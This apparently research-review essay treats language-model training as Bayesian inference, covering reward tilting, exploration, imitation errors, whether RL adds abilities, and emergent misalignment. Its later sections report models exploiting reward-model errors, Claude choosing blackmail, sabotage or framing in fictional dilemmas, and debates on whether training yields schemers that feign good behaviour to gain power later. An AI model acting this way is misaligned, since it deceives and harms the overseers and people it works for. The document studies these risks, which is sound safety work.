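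The reward often comes from a second network that developers trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Fitting that network is ordinary statistical estimation. The later optimisation takes the network's scores as given, however, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a language model can learn to exploit the network's errors.

The formula describes real conditioning in one case, where some replies are forbidden, such as those containing curse words, and all the others have equal reward. The target is then the reference distribution conditional on the reply being acceptable, so acceptable replies keep their relative probabilities. Even here, the condition is a hypothetical event that the developer imposes.

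Without the divergence penalty, the optimal policy no longer resembles a posterior. The policy with the highest average reward gives the third reply every time, and a Bayesian would need infinitely strong evidence to be that certain. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search were flawless, because the objective does not reward variety. They concede that their account does not yet explain some regularities of real training, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

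### Actions that buy information

A learner that predicts coin tosses sees the next toss whatever it forecasts, but a learner that acts sees only the results of what it tried. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a simple problem to show why Levine's scheme is not enough for such a learner. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the learner considers these equally likely. Every other action gives 0.999.

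Trying the unknown action once loses one point on average but has an even chance of adding a point to every later round, so a learner with many rounds to play should try it immediately. But its expected reward is 0, so a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(expected reward) would, with 100 actions, choose it only about once in 270 rounds. The formula includes the expected reward of each action but not the learner's uncertainty about that reward.

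O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with someone who knew the answer from the start. The best possible learner has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the posterior each round and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. The basic scheme's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. They add that such algorithms can still work extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

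The best learner in this problem is a Bayes-adaptive agent. It has a prior over possible environments, updates it by Bayes' rule after each result, and chooses actions taking into account how their results will change its beliefs. This is inference in the full sense, since the hypotheses are about the world and the observed rewards are evidence about them. Such an agent is rarely feasible, because even with two actions and two possible results, there are about a trillion different histories of 20 steps. Some problems allow shortcuts. In a simple bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates, it only has to remember how many times each arm has succeeded and failed.

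### Learning to behave like a Bayes-adaptive agent

Training can produce an approximation of such an agent without anyone programming in Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the theory for networks with memory that are trained on many tasks drawn from one distribution. As with learning from a prompt, the ideal is a Bayesian agent whose prior for each task is that task's frequency in training. The network therefore performs best when its memory holds whatever summary of the past that agent would need.

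Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared meta-trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the optimal solution. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks' forecasts and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

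Mikulik and colleagues also tested the process-level claim. For each kind of task, they trained a second network to translate the first network's memory states into the ideal agent's states, and found that the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation in the other direction was sometimes poor, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. For example, it may have separate states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which share one state in the ideal agent. A match between states is weak evidence on its own, because even some untrained networks showed it, presumably by storing every history differently. The evidence is stronger when the outputs match too. They caution that the result depends on training converging and on the network being able to represent the ideal policy, neither of which is assured on harder tasks.

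### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A network trained to imitate experts can go wrong even if its predictions about them are perfect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The training records come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. A model of these records correctly predicts that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random and, conditioning on that choice, predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, because the model, unlike the expert, chose without knowing where the prize was.

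Their second example, a bandit with five arms, shows how the error can persist despite contrary evidence. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator chooses arm 3. If an expert had chosen it, the probability that arm 3 is best would rise from 20% to 60%, and the imitator makes the same update after its own choice. If the arm then pays nothing, the imitator lowers the probability to 33%, which is still higher than the original 20%. The correct probability is 8%. Each time the imitator pulls arm 3 again and gets nothing, it doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm. After five failures, it is 89% sure that arm 3 is the best.

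In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, two imitators of this kind settled on a wrong arm. One chose the same bad arm 19 times although it paid out only five times. The remedy is for the agent to treat its own action as an intervention, something set from outside the model. The action is then evidence about its consequences but not about its causes, so the agent updates only on the payouts. In three runs with this change, the agents explored more and mostly chose the best arm by the end.

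The error is relevant to language models because they read their own generated words in the same way as words a user has typed. If a model has learned that people who assert something usually have grounds for it, it will treat its own guess as evidence that the guess is true. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm when the rest of the conversation is informative, and more when it is ambiguous. They also show that training on recordings of experts is not generally enough to fix the problem, because the model also needs to be shown what the expert would have done after the model's mistake. Reward training on a model's own outputs should discourage the error, because an agent that treats its own random choices as evidence gets less reward.

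### Does reward training create new abilities?

The reward-tilted policy multiplies probabilities that the reference model already gives, so it cannot produce a reply whose reference probability is zero. Language models give almost every string some probability, so in practice the limit is that a correct solution may be too rare to be reinforced. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight attempts at a time, more than 99% of these groups contain no success to learn from. Researchers disagree about how much training with automatically checked answers can do beyond making existing solutions more frequent.

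They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and reward training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that a base model solved, at least one of its solutions had sound reasoning. Training on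 a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, improved results at every k.

Later studies with different designs support the reweighting view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small model got right only after reward training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the reasoning models they were trained from. Most of the gain came from finishing within the length limit or from more often solving problems that the starting model could already solve. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% still qualified when Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

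Reweighting need not uniformly raise the probability of the base model's most likely answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sampled from a sharpened version of a base model's distribution and reported results similar to those of reward training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that this sampler gave no consistent gain on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with the same limit on length. They then had a base model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time.

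| Who writes the solution | AIME problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A few decisions therefore account for most of the improvement, and the base model makes them differently on its own. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

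The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks in which researchers control what the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model learned to merge several steps into one valid move, and it solved new problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reward training in stages.

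It is less clear how much the model must know beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but had no effect if the model had the separate skills and had never seen them combined. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on isolated mathematical skills, but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues' result also depended on whether pretraining had organised the simple steps into procedures.

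Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 95% makes it succeed 36% of the time. The model often got each step right before the improvement, but no feasible number of attempts would have revealed the whole solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this kind of argument to defend the claim of new abilities, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against equating pass@k with everything a model could produce.

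Totals can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked each problem and found that some became solvable for the first time during training, while a larger number stopped being solvable within 256 attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found the same imbalance across published models. This imbalance may not be inevitable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reward training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, but raised only pass@1 when the model had first learned from worked solutions.

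The losses are hard to reconcile with a Bayesian description of reward training. With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted policy raises the chance of success on every problem the reference model can sometimes solve, so pass@k should never fall on the training problems. The same holds without the penalty, since the best policy would then answer all of those problems correctly. Yet in Yue and colleagues' runs without a penalty, pass@256 fell as accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, and adding a small penalty made pass@128 much lower. The search is a more likely cause than the objective. According to work Yang cites, the model loses problems it rarely solves because no correct answer appears in a small group of attempts, so training doesn't reinforce one while updates for other problems change the same weights.

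## Fine-tuning as evidence about hidden causes

Fine-tuning a language model on a small set of examples can change how it answers unrelated questions. One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about who wrote them. Training to predict text already rewards a model for inferring what kind of source produced a prompt, and on this view fine-tuning shifts the same inference by changing the weights. If so, one could predict how a fine-tuned model will behave in new cases from what the training examples imply about their author.

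### A distribution over characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction. Developers turn it into an assistant by having it continue dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. The formal version of the persona selection model holds that pretraining supplies a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Training on a reply raises the probability of the characters who would have given it and lowers that of the others. The result is a posterior over characters, which the text of a conversation can shift further.

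Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the model initially gives a 2% probability that the author is malicious, and that a malicious author is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to write code with a security hole that nobody asked for. The odds of malice start at 1 to 49. One example of insecure code raises them to 10 to 49, or 17%, and a second raises them to 100 to 49, or 67%. But if the prompt asked for insecure code, an ordinary helpful author would be as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the probability stays at 2%.

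Real fine-tuning sets contain thousands of examples, and exact updating on that many would remove almost all doubt about anything they bear on. If a malicious author were even 1% more likely than another author to write each of 6,000 independent examples, the odds favoring the malicious author would rise by a factor of about 10²⁶. Doubt would remain only between authors who were equally likely to write the examples. Suppose another 8% of the prior belongs to an author who is careless about code but otherwise decent, and who writes insecure code as often as the malicious one. More code would not distinguish the two, so the posterior settles at 20% malicious and 80% careless. How broadly the model generalizes from the examples then depends on the prior. Marks and colleagues do not specify a prior, so their account predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

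Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, on which a fine-tuned model is still purely a predictor of text and fine-tuning has only conditioned it on new evidence. They consider this somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user describes a harmless task and a harmful one, says that a coin toss will decide which the Assistant must do, and begins to report the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's message in one such case, the result was the harmless task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version of the model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Learning more about the Assistant's character should not change a forecast of a coin toss, so training had changed something else as well. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to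 be writing.

Exact conditioning also cannot add new hypotheses, but during fine-tuning assistants learn Anthropic's format for operating software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew. SGD can give later examples more weight, so fine-tuning is at best an approximate update.

### What the model is meant to explain

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for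 a security course. This matches the toy calculation, in which insecure code is no longer evidence of malice once someone has requested it.

The effect also occurs with harmless data. Marks and colleagues cite a later experiment by Betley and others in which a model was trained to use archaic names for birds, which are evidence that a text's author lived long ago. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states.

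Inoculation prompting uses the security-course result as a training method. When developers have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour, they add a request for that behaviour to the prompts, and the model then misbehaves less when nobody asks it to. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

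A more mundane explanation is that the model may simply learn less, because a request makes the bad behaviour less surprising and so reduces the loss and its gradient. Nadaf checked this for the first step of training. An inoculating prompt reduced the step's push towards misaligned answers, while a scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The reduction remained when Nadaf compared only the directions of the steps, not their sizes. But Nadaf did not train these models to the end, so the check doesn't show that the same mechanism controls their final behaviour.

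A third finding comes from Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Under the persona selection model, a statement about a character and a sample of its behaviour are both evidence for the same hypothesis.

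Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also strengthened one of the model's internal features. The same feature was active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. When researchers artificially strengthened the feature, misalignment increased, and when they suppressed it, misalignment fell. Another study found that system prompts, examples in a prompt and fine-tuning data all shift models along the same internal directions for traits such as "evil". This would be expected if prompts and fine-tuning supply evidence about the same variable.

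The kind of bad answer used in fine-tuning also matters. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Answers written in the voice of an evil character produced much more misalignment on other questions than merely wrong answers, which produced almost no misalignment. The wrong answers lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil ones hardly affected them, so the misalignment was not a side effect of lost ability. An incompetent author gives wrong answers as readily as a malicious one does, so wrong answers are weak evidence of malice. However, the evil answers were closer in content to the misaligned test answers, so ordinary imitation could account for some of the difference.

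### Breadth as a by-product of training

Nadaf contrasts this inference account with an accumulation account, in which training strengthens whatever directions in the weights help with the narrow task. Some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour, which changes as a side effect.

Training the linear model with two weights on one observation at (1, 1) also changed its prediction at (1, 0), because the two inputs share a weight, even though nothing in the model represents an author. But training that starts with both weights at zero ends at the posterior mean, so in this case the change at (1, 0) is also the Bayesian update. Showing that fine-tuning changes answers to new questions therefore cannot decide between the two accounts. Showing that the training and test questions were connected before fine-tuning cannot decide between them either, since the linear model's inputs shared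 a weight from the start. The accounts make different predictions only if one can separate the part of the connection that runs through a representation of the author from the rest.

Some evidence fits the accumulation account well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters on several kinds of bad data and studied why this affected answers to some questions more than others. They compared the models' internal activity on each test prompt with their activity on the training prompts, both measured before fine-tuning. When the two overlapped more, fine-tuning tended to shift them in more similar directions. Activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. If fine-tuning instead led a model to infer a malicious author, the malice should show wherever it is relevant,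 whether or not a question resembles the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that talk of personas may describe a high-level correlation more than a mechanism, although their own evidence is largely correlational too.

They also cite work by Anna Soligo and others in which training reached a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrowly misaligned one. This could reflect the inductive biases of training, which often favour one general rule over a rule with exceptions. It could equally reflect a prior under which people who are harmful in only one subject are rare.

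### Removing the persona directions

Nadaf tried to tell the two accounts apart by intervening on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf first looked for directions in the model's internal activity that represent the speaker's character. The model read the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful, so any difference in activity had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, including code, this gave a subspace with four dimensions out of 5,120. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random subspaces would, and mostly did not coincide with directions that represent writing style.

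Nadaf then removed this shared persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

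This would be strong evidence for the inference account if the model had still learned to give bad advice in the subject it was trained on, but a score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. The model therefore had no narrow lesson to generalise. The removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, and Nadaf did not test for this. The score is also partly circular, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

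The random subspace is also an imperfect control because, although it had the same number of dimensions, it probably carried much less of the model's activity. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model shows that they can produce misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning normally causes misalignment through them. When Nadaf removed those directions from a model that had already been fine-tuned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared.

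Another test measured the shape of the loss. According to Nadaf, the strongest form of the inference account predicts a direction along which the original model's loss is flat, which would explain why the model's character changes so easily. Near a minimum, an ordinary loss grows as the square of the distance, and a flatter one grows as a higher power. Nadaf measured a power of 2.00 in every direction tested, and the method correctly recovered a power of 4 that Nadaf had planted. The loss was also about seven times as curved along the persona directions as along random ones. This evidence counts against the strong form, though a model could infer an author without any such flat direction.

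The security-course comparison gave mixed results. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational prompt. The difference was about 7% of the push the two had in common. After adjusting for step size, a first step on harmless conversation pushed harder than either. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5 to 8.0%, which is the opposite of what the inference account predicts.

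The accounts may also differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. In the toy example, bad medical advice would make it less likely that the author is careless only about code and more likely that the author is generally malicious. Nadaf found that training on a mixture of four subjects produced 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A mixture of just code and finance produced 41.0%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of fixed misaligned answers, showed more misalignment with the four-subject mixture, but in one of two comparisons the result reversed when the measure also included the probabilities of aligned answers.

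Nadaf concludes that the results favour inference, but that any fine-tuning also causes a larger drift. The evidence for an internal representation of character is good. The evidence that this representation explains the spread is much weaker, because the narrow behaviour was lost and the contrast was reversed. The evidence also comes from one model, which had already been through instruction training, so it does not show whether pretraining created the persona directions.

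### How far good behaviour spreads

If bad examples can make a model broadly worse, good ones should be able to make it broadly better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
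|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test. The inference account's explanation is that good behaviour alone is weak evidence about character. An assistant that fails to notice an opportunity for blackmail behaves the same way as one that rejects blackmail on principle, but a reply that gives ethical reasons rules out the inattentive assistant. Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader assessment of alignment than training on the similar dilemmas, even though the assistant in the advice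 data never faced a dilemma itself.

Kutasov and colleagues report an effect that mirrors inoculation prompting. Training on well-behaved replies reduced misalignment more when the training prompt had told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Statistical inference would predict this, because good behaviour against instructions is stronger evidence of good character. But the model also gives such replies a lower probability, which makes the gradient larger, so the accumulation account predicts the result too.

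Training on descriptions also helped, as training on demonstrations had. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. As with Pangolin, the training text contained descriptions of a character, not replies to copy.

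Training a model against a known failure sometimes improves its behavior in other situations and sometimes does not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten measured failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations. These tests are broader than the original ones, but they still cover failures that the researchers already knew about.

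Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This poses a difficulty for a theory in which a few thousand lines of bad code can change a model's whole character. A Bayesian could reply that good examples give the model less new information. In the toy calculation, the model already assigns a 98% probability to an ordinary author, so evidence that favours this author by ten to one raises the probability only to 99.8%. The remaining misbehaviour might come from situations where the model is not imitating the Assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

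The reply is plausible, but it shows how flexible the inference account is. With suitable characters and priors, the account can explain why what a model learns in fine-tuning generalizes widely, and also why it does not generalize at all.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better test would repeat Nadaf's removal of the persona directions on a model that clearly shows the difference between insecure and educational code. The narrow task should be writing insecure code, and a program that detects security holes should measure how well the model learns it, independently of alignment ratings. The random directions removed as a control should account for as much of the model's activity as the persona directions do. The researchers should also check that the altered model can still portray a bad character on request.

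The prompts should also vary in how much the code reveals about its author. Some would ask for insecure code, some would not mention security, and some would ask for secure code, where a security hole would be stronger evidence of malice. To fix their predictions before any fine-tuning, researchers could measure the strength of this evidence by asking the original model to write as a malicious programmer and as an ordinary one, and comparing the probabilities it gives to the code in each role.

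If the inference account is right, misalignment should increase with the measured evidence, and removing the persona directions should prevent misalignment while the model still learns to write insecure code. If the model still gave misaligned answers after the removal, their spread would not depend on those directions, and the accumulation account would be the better explanation.

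## Arguments from counting and simplicity about what a trained system will want

Several researchers have tried to predict a future system's goals by treating training as a random draw from all the models that would do well in it. They worry mainly about scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands its own training and seeks high reward there in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods and long real-world tasks to train a model that is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

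A schemer and a model with the intended goal can behave identically throughout training. When they do, the training data cannot distinguish them, and inductive bias determines which one training produces.

### The counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly as follows:

1. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It might want gold coins in the episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
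2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making as many paperclips as possible over all time. Any such goal gives it a reason to earn reward now and seek power later.
3. So more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
4. Other things being equal, SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

Premise 2 holds only if scheming is a good strategy. For example, a model that behaves well to protect its goal gains nothing if training keeps changing the goal anyway.

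The step from 3 to 4 treats every model as equally likely. Carlsmith does not rely on it, because SGD may favour one class of models over another. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for each non-scheming goal, and each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would cancel the ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith instead gives weight to a "hazy" version, which says that many different goals lead to scheming, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is reason to think that training avoids it. Carlsmith admits that this version is unprincipled.

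In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) makes the counting argument with an analogy to three kinds of people who obey the Bible. A Christ wants exactly what God wants, a Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and a Pascal, who corresponds to a schemer, obeys to avoid punishment. There is only one way to be a Christ and a few ways to be a Luther, but many ways to be a Pascal, who can care about anything in the long term.

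Hubinger applies this counting argument to the case where training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes, and cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence that training works this way. Hubinger also argues that training would produce schemers if the path does matter, but that argument does not treat training as a random draw.

### The same count predicts that networks never generalise

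In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training data can give any answers. There are therefore more networks that only memorise, so by this reasoning SGD should select one of them.

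Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. Of all the functions that answer those 992 correctly, only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million gets more than half of the other problems right, yet trained networks do generalise to new problems.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* that networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. They trained one network normally to read house numbers in photographs. They trained another with the same architecture, starting weights and settings, but added a second term to its loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of photographs. Both networks classified every training photograph correctly. On test photographs,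 the normal network was right 97.1% of the time and the "poisoned" one 28.2%. In a simpler task, they found bad solutions close to every point they checked along SGD's path.

Huang and colleagues attribute SGD's success to volume. They measured the volume of the region around each solution where the training loss stays below 0.1. For the house-number images, the regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce such a ratio. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region 9% wider in every direction has about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

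Counting functions and counting parameter settings can give very different probabilities that a trained system will generalise badly. Suppose 1,000 functions fit the training data and 999 of them generalise badly, but those 999 together fill only a millionth of the volume of parameter settings that fit. A function drawn at random from the 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of being a bad one, while a parameter setting drawn at random from that volume has a one in a million chance of giving a bad one. The 999 bad functions could instead fill nearly all of the volume, because the number of functions does not determine how much volume each one fills.

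Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only division is "it happens or it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. They reject the principle altogether and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. But a figure that low needs positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, and rejecting a bad argument for scheming does not provide it.

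### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion of their essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but replied that the proper count is over programs or parameter settings. Suppose a computer reads random bits as a program. Fitting some points with a straight line takes 20 particular bits, and later bits have no effect. Memorising the points takes 40 particular bits, and the next 30 set the answers for new inputs. There are about a billion memorising functions and only one line. But one random string in 2²⁰ starts with the program for the line, and only one in 2⁴⁰ starts with any memorising program, so the line is about a million times as probable, and this count correctly predicts generalisation.

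According to Hubinger, the same method can still favour schemers. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to write down, making a goal long-term takes 20, and specifying which long-term goal it is takes another 25. Any particular schemer then needs 45 bits and is much less probable than the model with the intended goal. But every setting of the last 25 bits gives a schemer, so all schemers together have a combined probability of 2⁻²⁰, about a thousand times the intended goal's 2⁻³⁰.

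The number of possible long-term goals cancels out of this calculation, as the number of memorising functions did, so the result depends only on whether *l* is smaller than *a*. Hubinger thinks it is, but accepts that others could dispute this. Nobody has measured either number in a network.

Belrose objected that neural networks are not random programs, and that it is unclear what "algorithm" means here. A network has weights and computes a function from inputs to outputs. There may be no further fact about which program it runs, so there may be nothing definite to count. Hubinger conceded that random programs are an unrealistic model of training. He was happy to count parameter settings instead, but thought nobody yet understands them well enough to do so.

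Assigning separate bits to the goal also assumes that the goal is a separate part of the model. Belrose and Pope doubt this, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They see a system's goal as only a summary of its behaviour. Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, people buy flights to New York because they want to be there and know that a flight would get them there.

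### Does good generalisation count against scheming?

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith accepts that hazy counting would have given overfitting a substantial probability, but denies that this discredits the method. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, we should think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that he recently played golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting was a poor guide to Bob's leisure, but we have learned little about what he eats.

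Anyone who cites the success of deep learning as evidence against scheming has to name a property that SGD favours, and show that non-schemers have it and schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but Hubinger argues that schemers are simple. On that view, the absence of overfitting is a reason to expect scheming, because a single long-term goal can account for good behaviour on every training task.

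Belrose and Pope suggest a different property. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues indicate that it could succeed. Carlsmith counters that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the change. Both are right, since Belrose and Pope describe the schemer's outputs and Carlsmith describes its goal, so the dispute depends on which of these the bias of training applies to. Measurements of that bias concern outputs, which favours Belrose and Pope. But the measurements come from tasks much simpler than long-term planning, in which a small change of input, such as a single word in an instruction, often calls for a large change of output.

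Ordinary test results do not help to settle the matter, since a schemer would also do well on new cases that resembled its training.

### How much simpler could a schemer's goal be?

The simplicity argument compares the simplest model of each kind instead of counting models. Hubinger treats a model as a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and assumes that all capable models need similar world models and search procedures. A model that shares the developers' intended goal needs a longer objective as that goal gets more complicated, while a schemer's objective can stay as short as "gold coins, for ever".

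Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the saving is tiny. If 1% of a model with a trillion parameters stores 10,000 concepts like honesty, each takes about a million parameters, so omitting one would save a millionth of the model. But a schemer still needs the concept to understand what its trainers want, so it saves only on the pointer that marks one concept as the goal. A pointer that can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits, or about 50 parameters at one bit each.

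Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why simplicity matters. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 bits is negligible in a model with a trillion parameters. But if training draws a model from a posterior in which each extra bit halves a model's probability, a 50-bit advantage multiplies the odds in favor of the simpler goal by about 10¹⁵.

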